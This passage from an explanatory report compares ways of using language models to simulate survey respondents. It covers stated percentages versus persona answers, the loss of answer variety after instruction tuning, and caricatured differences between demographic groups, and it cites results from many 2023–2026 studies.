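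Errors were also easier to predict for stated percentages than for single answers. Gong and colleagues trained a regression to predict the error from the question's text and the group's demographics. On questions left out of the training data, it explained 53% of the variation in error for stated percentages. For single answers, its predictions were worse than assuming the average error every time. A pollster could therefore identify in advance some of the questions and groups for which stated percentages are likely to be unreliable. For example, errors were about 0.015 higher for conservative groups than for moderates, other things being equal.

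Both prompts in this study were in the third person, so it too is evidence about the form of the answer. It does not show that a second-person prompt such as "You are a conservative woman" would have done equally badly, but grammatical person has only small effects on demographic simulations, so a very different result is unlikely.

### Whether more varied personas would help

The identical answers are unsurprising because Gong and colleagues used the same coarse description 20 times. Twenty real conservative white women would differ in age, religion, income and region, but the prompt mentioned none of these.

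Whether variety would help depends on where the disagreement in a group comes from. If b stands for a detailed background, the group's distribution is an average over the backgrounds of its members:

P(answer | group) = Σ P(answer | b) × P(b | group)

Suppose 60% of a group is over 50 and favours a policy, while everyone younger opposes it. Varied personas can recover the 60/40 split even if the model always gives the same answer for a given persona. But if people of every age, income and religion in the group split 60/40, and the model gives the more common answer for each persona, every answer will favour the policy, however many personas the researcher writes. Real groups fall between these cases, since demographics explain some disagreement but leave a lot unexplained.

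Jang and colleagues tested the objection most directly. They copied the demographics of real Pew respondents into their personas and still got a distance of 0.48 from the survey, compared with 0.22 for stated percentages. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark from July 2026, compared stated distributions with single answers on the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and found the same advantage for stated distributions.

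Longer descriptions have not solved the problem either. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Each persona had 14 attributes taken from a real participant, including occupation, religion, home language and parents' education, and the model answered 30 times as each persona. The average answers were moderately close to the real ones, typically off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but the simulated opinions varied too little.

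On some questions, practically every persona gave the same answer. The survey asks whether various acts are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). On seven of the 19 acts, including theft, bribery and benefit fraud, the simulated average was 1.00, so practically every persona must have answered "never". The real averages for these seven ran from 1.29 for terrorism to 2.51 for benefit fraud. Virtually every persona also agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies, giving an average of 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the real average was 1.24.

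Lam and colleagues did not ask GPT-5.4 to estimate percentages, so their study can't show whether its estimates would have been more accurate than the answers it gave when simulating Singaporeans. They found that the model was about as accurate, or slightly more accurate, when it answered the whole questionnaire in one call instead of separate calls, and that this cost half as much. Splitting up the questionnaire therefore doesn't explain the lack of variety in the answers.

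*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) combines the two methods. Each persona gives a percentage for every option, and the researchers average these percentages over the personas. The model then outputs the formula's P(answer | b) directly, and a persona torn between two options no longer has to count as a full vote for one of them. Because this design keeps the persona but removes the single answer, comparing it with an ordinary persona sample shows how much of the error comes from forcing a choice.

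### How much the group's name adds

If a model's percentages are accurate because it has learned about the group, they should become less accurate when the prompt leaves the group out. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this with 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. They asked each question with and without a demographic description, and compared both results with the group's real answers. The scores below are based on Wasserstein distance and averaged over five models. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

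| Survey | Percentages, no group | Percentages, group named | Single answers, no group | Single answers, group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor | 82.3 | 84.0 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| OpinionQA | 83.5 | 83.4 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| World Values Survey | 74.6 | 75.9 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| Average | 80.1 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

Asking for percentages raised the average score by 16 or 17 points, while naming the group raised it by one point at most. The effect of naming the group varied between models. On OpinionQA, it lowered Llama 3.2 90B's score from 86.8 to 83.4 and raised OLMo 2 7B's from 65.4 to 68.5.

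The likely explanation is that groups' opinions overlap a great deal. A model that predicts well how people in general answer a question will be roughly right about Catholics, women and people on middle incomes, even without information specific to those groups. The accuracy of stated percentages is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially for researchers who want to know how groups differ, because a model could get a good average score while missing most of those differences.

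The experiment may understate how much naming a group helps. The prompts that named a group began with wording like "Imagine you are" and then, for stated percentages, asked for a distribution. This mixes the two instructions awkwardly, because one person doesn't have a distribution of answers. "What percentage of Catholics would say yes?" might have worked better. The single answers were at a disadvantage too, because Kambhatla and colleagues collected only five per question, so each share had to be a multiple of 20%. The scores also cover only the held-out tenth of the questions, which includes about four from the World Values Survey.

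Kambhatla and colleagues then tried to correct the distributions with real data. They trained a regression to predict the real percentage for an option from the model's percentage, and applied it to the held-out questions. When the prompt named the group, the correction raised the average score for stated percentages from 81.1 to 86.2, and the average for single answers from 64.0 to 84.7. One to ten real distributions were often enough to train the regression. With the correction, the choice between the two methods seems almost irrelevant, since the gap between their scores shrinks from 17 points to 1.5.

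The detailed results suggest that the high scores after correction are weak evidence that single answers contain the same information as stated percentages. Without a group in the prompt, nine of the 15 corrected scores on the World Values Survey are exactly 80.3, although they come from different models and different ways of collecting the answers. The regression adjusts each percentage separately, without using which option it belongs to. If the model's percentages were uninformative and the regression returned the same number for every option, rescaling would produce an even split for any model, which would explain the identical scores. It would also mean that an even split scored 80.3 on these questions, better than the 74.6 that the models' stated percentages averaged before correction.

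*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from demographic descriptions when predicting individual respondents' answers. The study used 31 questions and about 2,600 American participants from the World Values Survey. The researchers asked two models each question with a persona built from up to eight of the participant's attributes, and again with no persona. They checked how often the model's answer matched the participant's.

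| Method | Exact matches, Llama 2 13B | Exact matches, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Persona | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| Random choice | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Neither difference between persona and no persona is statistically significant. The average changes are small, but a few questions changed more. For instance, personas improved both models' exact matches on confidence in the United Nations. Some of the largest changes for demographic groups were in groups with few participants, where chance has the most influence.

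This result is narrower than the comparisons above, because a model can match few individual answers and still produce accurate percentages. It shows that the eight attributes gave these models almost no usable information about the participants' answers. Both models are also weak by current standards, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen3 4B is small enough to run on a laptop. Taday Morocho and colleagues therefore give a good reason to include a no-persona condition in any study, but much less reason to think personas are useless in larger models.

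### Personas built from real answers

Demographics may be the wrong information to put in a persona. Two Ghanaians of the same age and education can disagree about religion and authority, and those attitudes probably predict their other opinions better than their age does. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* tests this idea with the World Values Survey. The researchers built each persona from one real participant's answers to ten questions about values, on subjects such as religion and authority, and rewrote each answer as a sentence beginning with "You". The model then answered 35 other questions from the survey as that person, and the researchers averaged the answer-option probabilities over all the personas from each country.

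They compared these value personas with demographic personas and with an instruction to answer as a typical person from the country. They tested recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, on ten places such as Moldova, Ghana, Japan and the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the country's average answer with the least error. The improvement was largest for places that are scarce in training data, such as Ghana, and smaller for the United Kingdom, where a country label already worked fairly well. The advantage held across most of the questions, and much of it remained with only a few personas.

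This is the best evidence here that personas can improve estimates of a population, but the method requires real answers from that population. A country label gives the model only a name, while the value personas give it ten survey answers from each of many residents. A fairer comparison, which the study did not test, would be a distribution prompt that included the country's real percentages on the same ten questions. Such a prompt may well be accurate, because when Meister and colleagues added real percentages for five similar questions to their prompts, accuracy improved for every model except GPT-3.5, and for the human guessers too.

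Value personas produced more varied answers than country labels did, but still far less variety than real people. The researchers corrected this in a separate step. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the distribution, but on a rating scale this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. They therefore added a second factor that pulls it back:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

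Here p(k) is the model's probability for option k, r(k) is the option's position on the scale, T controls the flattening, and β is chosen to restore the original average. Suppose a model assigns 1%, 2%, 7%, 80% and 10% to the options on a five-point scale, for an average of 3.96. Flattening with T = 2 lowers the average to 3.69. The second factor brings it back to 3.96, and the fourth option ends up with about 55% instead of 80%.

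The researchers chose T for each question using real answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions were about as varied as human answers. The correction preserves the average by design, so it can't fix a wrong one. If a model greatly underestimates how religious Ghanaians are, the corrected answers will show a realistic amount of disagreement around an average that is still too low. The correction therefore doesn't affect the comparison of errors between value personas and country labels.

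### Published polls and the age of the models

Many of these surveys were public before the models finished training. The Cooperative Election Study released its 2022 data in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data included results broken down by their 20 groups, but they could not rule it out.

Such contamination would probably favour stated percentages. Newspapers and polling organisations publish results as percentages, so a model that has memorised "54% say belief in God is important" can repeat the figure when prompted for a percentage. The memorised figure helps less when the model must give a single answer as one person. Comparisons on old surveys could therefore exaggerate how much more accurate stated percentages would be than persona answers on a new question.

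But contamination can't be the whole explanation. In a preliminary experiment, Meister and colleagues told models the exact probability that a biased coin would land on heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" did not match the number in the prompt, while their stated percentages and sequences of 30 flips came much closer. Memorization can't explain this difference, because every prompt contained the correct answer.

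Meister and colleagues collected the book ratings for the study, which makes them a partial check on whether the models were recalling published polls. Describing a group helped the models less with books than with political questions, as one would expect if they remembered those polls. But the human guessers had the same difficulty, and they presumably had not memorised Pew's results. Political affiliation is probably just a weaker guide to a person's taste in novels than to their views on abortion.

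Predictions made before a poll's results are available avoid the problem altogether, and stated percentages look less accurate in these tests. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a public archive of questions that Cen and other researchers had put to models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompts asked what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate in exit polls. Parikh and colleagues compared the replies with five national polls from July to October 2024.

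All nine model configurations that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The typical prediction was around 60%, about 10 to 15 percentage points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, usually 5% to 10%, and their direction depended on the poll. Giving the models internet access did not consistently help, even though it let them look up recent polls.

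Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a decade of coverage of Trump but little about Harris as a presidential candidate. The prompts asked about voters in an exit poll, while the benchmarks were ordinary polls, some of them of all adults. Some mismatch was therefore inevitable, but this difference would not account for errors of 30 points or more. The study shows that asking for percentages does not prevent large errors when opinion is new or changing quickly, which is often when people most want a poll. It had no persona condition, so it does not show whether simulated voters would have done better.

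Another limitation is that Meister, Gong, Kambhatla and their colleagues all tested models released before 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Both the Singapore study and the value-persona study still found too little variety in GPT-5.4's persona answers. There is less evidence about how accurately 2026 models state percentages. They may contain more information about particular groups than earlier models did, in which case naming the group could now make more difference than it did in the study by Kambhatla and colleagues.

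## Why repeated persona answers pile up on one option

Simulated respondents agree with one another too often, even when researchers give them varied backgrounds. Jang and colleagues found that a tuned model often can't draw answers at random in the proportions stated in its prompt, even when the prompt contains no persona or opinion question. This problem is more basic than any wrong ideas the model may have about what each kind of person thinks.

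### Drawing from a stated distribution

GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, was told to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It returned A in all 200 separate calls at the ordinary temperature of 1. When the percentages were swapped, it returned B all 200 times. The model was therefore using the percentages, but as if the more likely option were the correct answer. Another prompt told it to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it also never gave 5.

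They later repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.4. The table compares how often the most common answer should have occurred with how often it did.

| Requested distribution | Correct share | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 70% | 100% | 77% |
| 50/30/20 | 50% | 98% | 95% |
| 50/50, on the first and last of five options | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | 40% | 100% | 50% |
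| Equal shares for five options | 20% | 94% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 is clearly better, and it is nearly right on the 70/30 target. But progress is uneven, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, gave one answer in at least 95% of calls for each target.

GPT-4o was much better at describing the distribution. When asked for the percentages, or for a list of 20 answers in the right proportions, it came within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the target every time. Jang and colleagues call this difference the KNOWS/DOES split. "KNOWS" overstates what these targets test, because the model only has to repeat percentages that are already in the prompt. Only questions whose answers are not in the prompt, such as survey questions, can show that a model has learned a distribution.

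The sampling failure is well established. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) had already described it for coins and dice. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked GPT-4o to flip a coin that should land on tails 70% of the time. GPT-4o's error score was exactly what a model would get by answering "tails" in all 1,000 calls.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

Researchers who want more varied answers often raise the sampling temperature. The temperature acts on the scores, called logits, from which the model computes its token probabilities. If options A and B have scores a and b, the temperature T enters as follows:

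P(A) / P(B) = exp((a − b) / T)

When the target was 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o's score for A was 14.75 higher than its score for B. This makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at a temperature of 1. At 2, the highest temperature OpenAI's interface allows, B would still come up only once in about 1,600 calls. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17.

Such a temperature would also ruin the output, because it flattens the scores of all the other tokens. A token that scored 20 points below A would still be about a third as likely as A, and there are many thousands of such tokens. Meister and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling only the answer options when they flattened GPT-4's answer probabilities.

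Rescaling only the options' probabilities still requires the right temperature, which varies between questions. Correcting the ratio of the top two options takes a temperature of about 7 for the 50/30/20 target and more than 55 for the 40/30/15/10/5 target. A researcher would have to know the real split to choose the temperature. On 13 survey questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the real results only from 0.479 to 0.463.

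Asking for a distribution can also make the answers pile up more on one option. With no instruction about proportions, A's score was 6.5 points higher than B's. Asking for a 70/30 split more than doubled that gap.

### Prompts that try to correct the model

Jang and colleagues tried seven corrected versions of the plain sampling prompt, all of which still asked for one answer per call. They told the model what it had been doing wrong, apologized for unclear instructions, named the bias, or showed it 20 correctly distributed examples. Averaged over five targets, the plain prompt scored 0.52 and the corrected prompts scored between 0.43 and 0.52.

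The third-person correction described the past answers and the target as facts about "the assistant". It scored 0.50, almost the same as the plain prompt, and the small improvement came entirely from one target. This fits the earlier evidence that pronouns make little difference to demographic simulations, but it does not test survey wording, because the prompt did not ask how another person would answer.

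The most instructive failure came from a prompt that told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls, but every number it picked was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. GPT-4o is also poor at picking random numbers when that is the whole task. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

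Asking for a list of 20 answers worked because the model was writing out the proportions, much like stating percentages, rather than drawing 20 times. Different calls produced nearly the same sequence, and for a fair coin the list alternated between heads and tails. When the prompt asked for a list of one, the answers piled up on one option as much as before.

Some prompts can make a model sample more accurately. Misaki and Akiba told models to write a random string of characters and then convert it into a choice, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. On the 30/70 coin, this cut GPT-4o's error by 92%, to the equivalent of missing the target by roughly 13 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did about as well as a computer's random number generator. For a survey, however, the model would first have to work out the right percentages,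 and a researcher who has those can draw from them with ordinary software.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Base models are better at this task than their tuned versions. Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned pairs from three model families on five targets, and the table gives the average distance from the target.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
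| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable samplers either, since each missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. In an exception to the general pattern, the tuned Llama did better than its base version on the 70/30 target, with a nearly perfect score of 0.02 compared with 0.15. Tuning seems to strengthen a tendency that pretraining already produced.

The open OLMo-2 family made it possible to follow the change through training, because its developers released a model from every stage:

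| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, on examples of good replies | 0.321 |
| After preference optimization, on pairs of better and worse replies | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model it started from.

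The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none, which weakens these comparisons. To check whether this mattered, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and moved a base model's weights in steps toward those of its tuned version. The distance for Qwen rose from 0.198 at the base weights to 0.459 at the tuned weights, and to 0.519 when they went a quarter further in the same direction. The prompt format therefore explains some of Qwen's gap, but most of it comes from the weights.

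Each stage also builds on the one before, so the OLMo-2 figures can't show how much variety each training method would remove on its own. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the loss at each stage depends on the training data. They measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, for two 7B versions of the later Olmo 3. The version trained to reason using examples from just two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference optimization. The version trained on more varied sources lost 38% in the first stage and another 23% in the second. Both kept little more than a third of the base model's variety.

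Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters cause part of the problem because they prefer familiar-sounding text. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, they tended to rate the reply that a base model found more probable as more helpful. If α is the strength of this preference and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the base model, then among equally good answers, ideal preference training gives

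P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the favourite option's share. With γ = 5, a 70/30 split becomes about 99/1. This effect can't be the whole cause, because OLMo-2 had already become worse during supervised fine-tuning, before it saw any preference data. The tuned Mistral model was also much worse than its base, although public descriptions of its training mention no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

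Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models only up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, whose base versions are not public. Two studies of other tasks included 70-billion-parameter models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, the base models came much closer to choosing each number equally often than the tuned ones, which strongly preferred 7. Zhang and colleagues found that the variety of poems from a 70B Llama model fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimization. Tuning therefore reduced variety at 70B in both studies, but neither used survey questions.

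Tuning can improve survey simulation. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions tuning lowered scores. The tuned models stated percentages, so asking a model to describe a group's answers does not prevent all the harm from tuning. However, the base models were measured differently, which may explain part of the result.

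### From coins to survey questions

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 five-point survey questions from OpinionQA. They compared single answers from 100 personas with the percentages from one call that named no persona and asked how the population would divide among the options.

In one study, the model answered each of 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times. In 57 of the 100, it gave the same answer every time. In 80, one answer made up more than 90% of the replies.

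| Method | Distance from Pew's results |
|---|---|
| 100 personas, one answer each | 0.459 |
| 100 personas copied from the question's actual respondents | 0.484 |
| One description of the population | 0.22 |

Chance explains little of the error in the first two rows, since the answers of 100 randomly chosen real people would differ from a five-option distribution by at most about 0.08 on average. The second row also rules out a poor choice of personas as the cause, at least for the six demographic traits in the descriptions.

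The description did better than personas even on the 25 questions where it was least accurate, scoring 0.339 against 0.494 (lower is better). The researchers chose these questions, a selection unfair to the description, to test whether personas would be safer on questions the model doesn't know well. In a new population with no survey to check against, though, nobody can tell how accurate the description is.

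### Varying the order and wording of the question

Some simulations need an individual answer from each persona, for example because the simulated people will later talk to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues propose a method called Prompt-Perturbed Argyle. For each call, it randomly chooses one of 36 combinations of option order, question phrasing, and persona position in the prompt. The method needs no extra calls and reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

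On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order produced 60% of the improvement, and changing only the phrasing produced 56%. Changing both produced nearly all of it, so the position of the persona hardly mattered. Changing the spacing, punctuation and opening words of the prompt produced only 13%.

When nearly all the answers are the same, almost any added variety, even pure noise, will reduce the distance. The researchers therefore checked whether the new variety had a sensible structure. Noise should blur the differences between parties, but the number of questions on which Democratic and Republican personas differed significantly rose from 27 to 33 out of 50. The correlation between the size of the personas' party gap and the real one also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68. The gap was in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%, but this comparison covered only 25 questions, so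 the increase amounts to three more questions.

In two open models, the combined persona answers also moved closer to the percentages the model stated when asked directly. For Qwen3-8B, the distance between the two fell from 0.507 to 0.291, whereas an even spread was 0.360 from the stated percentages. This is reasonable evidence that the method recovers some real information.

Shuffling the options probably also flattens the answers somewhat. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, shuffling spreads its answers evenly, whatever people really think. Misaki and Akiba tested a similar method with 50 paraphrases and shuffled options. It worked well when every option should have been equally common, and less well when one option should have received half the answers. Prompt-Perturbed Argyle made Qwen2.5 7B less accurate on eight two-option survey questions, where its distance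 rose from 0.150 to 0.222. An average of 0.36 is also unimpressive in absolute terms, since an even spread scored 0.363, though on the different set of questions that Meister and colleagues used.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues turned the description approach into a general method for getting varied output. Their Verbalized Sampling prompt asks for several responses, usually five, each with a probability. For a survey question with fixed options, this amounts to asking for a distribution, and Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts on their 100 questions (0.23 against 0.22).

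The method is more distinctive when answers are open-ended, and it can be combined with a persona. Zhang and colleagues used real participants' personas to simulate people being persuaded to donate to charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and the software picked one to continue the conversation, so the model didn't have to make the random choice itself. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people than with ordinary prompting, and GPT-4.1 matched a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on real conversations.

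*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tests a survey version of this idea, which averages the percentages stated by 30 personas. On two OpinionQA polls, personas drawn from other surveys, film reviews, shopping histories or the model's own knowledge gave distances between 0.15 and 0.20. Replacing them with a single trait, such as "You are Male", gave 0.18 on one poll and 0.13 on the other, so the detailed personas added little. The questions and the model differ from those of Jang and colleagues, but the low distances suggest that adopting a persona does little harm when the model can answer in percentages.

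It is less clear how much adding probabilities helps. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain list of jokes 2.93, and a list with probabilities 3.01. Probabilities made more difference for poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on simple questions with many correct answers, Verbalized Sampling gave about as many of them as asking for all the answers in one list, and sometimes fewer.

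Zhang and colleagues argue that the stated probabilities recover the variety of the base model. As evidence, they asked a model to name US states, and the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. This is a good sign for creative writing, but a survey is meant to measure how many people hold an opinion, and how often people express it online may be a poor guide to that.

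### Training models to give varied answers

Changes to training can address the problem more directly, and early results suggest that they can reverse the collapse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small tuned models further on real answers to three large surveys. They divided the rate at which two of a model's answers to the same prompt match by the rate at which two people's answers match. If a group splits 60/40, two random members agree 52% of the time, so a model that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1.

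A ratio of 1 means that the answers vary as much as people's do, but they can still be wrong. For example, a model that splits 40/60 where people split 60/40 also has a ratio of 1. The method also needs many real survey answers, and the models tested had only 2 to 4 billion parameters. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) instead changes the later stages of training to teach models to match whole distributions across many tasks. In 9 of 15 comparisons, the resulting models' probabilities matched actual frequencies better than both the base model's and the ordinary tuned version's.

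## Caricature: exaggerated differences between groups and lost variety within them

A simulation can get a country's overall opinion exactly right and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose a country has two equal-sized groups. In group A, 55% favour a policy and 45% oppose it, while in group B, 45% favour it and 55% oppose it. National opinion is split 50/50, and knowing someone's group helps very little in predicting their opinion.

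Statisticians measure how little with the share of variance that group membership explains, written η² (eta squared). Score each answer 1 for "favour" and 0 for "oppose". When half the answers are 1 and half are 0, their variance is 0.25. The group averages of 0.55 and 0.45 each lie 0.05 from the national average, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025:

η² = variance between groups / total variance = 0.0025 / 0.25 = 1%

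The table compares this population with two simulations of it. In one, every persona gives its group's majority answer. In the other, a model gives slightly wrong percentages for both groups.

| | Group A in favour | Group B in favour | National total | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| Personas that give the majority answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
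| Stated percentages | 65% | 35% | 50% | 9% |

Both simulations match the national total exactly, because the error in one group cancels the error in the other. The personas turn a slight tendency into a rule without exceptions. The stated percentages are off by only 10 points in each group, but they triple the gap between the groups. Since η² equals the square of the gap in this example, tripling the gap makes group membership look nine times as informative as it is.

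Both simulations are caricatures because group membership determines the simulated opinions more than it determines those of real members. When measured, this error is called over-determination, meaning that the attributes in the prompt explain more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's answers.

The personas also flatten the groups, which means they lose the variety of opinion within each one. In this example, the 45% minority in each group has disappeared. But flattening does not always make groups look different. If every persona in both groups chose "favour", there would be no variety within either group and no difference between them.

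A stereotype is a generalisation about what members of a group are like, for example that women care about housework. It may be false or roughly true on average. A model can repeat a stereotype while still giving a group's members varied opinions. It can also caricature a group on a question that has no familiar stereotype.

### Caricature in open-ended text

Explained variance requires answers that can be coded as numbers. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed an early measure for free text. They reasoned that a caricature in art exaggerates the features that set its subject apart, so they looked for individuation, which makes the subject recognisable, and exaggeration.

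They tested GPT-4 with 15 personas, including "a nonbinary person", "a conservative" and a neutral "person". In one setting, a third-person prompt told the model to write a comment that the persona had posted to an online forum on a given topic. In the other, the prompt began with "I am" and the persona, followed by an interview question. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

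To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the persona's texts from those of the neutral person on the same topic. An accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, would mean that the persona had made no detectable difference. The classifier did better than chance for every persona, and its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona in the interviews. High accuracy alone does not show caricature, since real groups also differ on many topics.

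Measuring exaggeration took two more sets of texts: the persona writing with no topic, and the neutral person writing about the topic. The words that distinguish these sets mark the two ends of a scale. The researchers used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to place each text on that scale. If s is the average position of the persona's texts about the topic, then

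exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

where s_topic is the average for the neutral person and s_persona is the average for the persona with no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona's comments about, say, computers read like anyone's comments about computers. A score of 1 means that they read like the persona writing about nothing in particular.

The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores in the forum setting. When the topic was computers and electronics, the neutral persona discussed the technology while the nonbinary persona discussed identity. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, perhaps because a vague topic gives the model little to write about except the persona.

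The "woman" persona scored low on exaggeration, but its texts were full of stereotypes. When the prompt gave no topic, one of its posts praised a new vacuum cleaner for making cleaning easier. So a low caricature score does not guarantee that a portrayal is free of stereotypes.

The method is also limited because, like marked-word counts, it compares a model's texts only with other texts by the same model. Real nonbinary people may also mention their identity online more often than other people do, and the score cannot show how much more would be an exaggeration. Surveys allow a comparison with real people.

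### Over-determined answers in two surveys

Chen, Zhu and Zheng made that comparison in July 2026. Their benchmark, *When Synthetic Users Fail*, uses 10 questions about social attitudes from the General Social Survey of American adults and 16 about values from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. For each question, they gave four models the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents. The American profiles included political views and party.

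Each profile went into two prompts. The single-answer prompt told the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer and to reply with one option. The distribution prompt asked for the probability that the respondent would choose each option. Both prompts called for third-person predictions about one individual, so any caricature in the results arose without the model adopting a persona.

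The researchers scored the totals with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. To measure over-determination, they subtracted the η² of the human answers from that of the model's answers. The table gives the median difference, in percentage points, across combinations of question and attribute.

| Survey and model | Error in total, single answers | Error in total, distributions | Excess variance explained, single answers | Excess variance explained, distributions |
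|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| World Values Survey | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.046 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.293 | 0.046 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

The table omits the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, because 57% of its replies to the distribution prompt on the American survey and 85% on the international one were unreadable. Haiku's figures for the World Values Survey are less reliable because 40% of its distributions there were also unreadable.

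Asking for distributions reduced the error in the totals by 78% to 88%, but its effect on over-determination was much less consistent. Over-determination fell for Llama on both surveys, changed little for Sonnet on the World Values Survey, and rose somewhat for both Claude models on the American questions. A researcher who checked only the totals would conclude that the prompt had nearly solved the problem.

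Some cases are much more extreme than the medians. Across seven political categories, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, the share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the people who run banks and financial institutions ranged only from 13% to 24%. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers, but up to 67% in the models' answers. On whether men should work while women look after the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

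Chance cannot account for a result like 67%, but the smaller differences in the table deserve some caution. With 100 simulated people in seven political categories, politics would appear to explain about 6% of the variation in the answers even if it had no influence. The human figures come from thousands of respondents, so chance inflates them far less. Only three of the ten American questions have ordered answers, which η² requires. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the same pattern across all ten questions using a measure that works for unordered answers, but small samples inflate that measure too.

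They then asked what would happen if a company or campaign used the simulation to choose which segment of the population to target. With Sonnet's single answers, the segment that appeared most extreme was the wrong one for 50% of question-attribute combinations on the American survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. The typical simulated gap between the highest and lowest segments was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.

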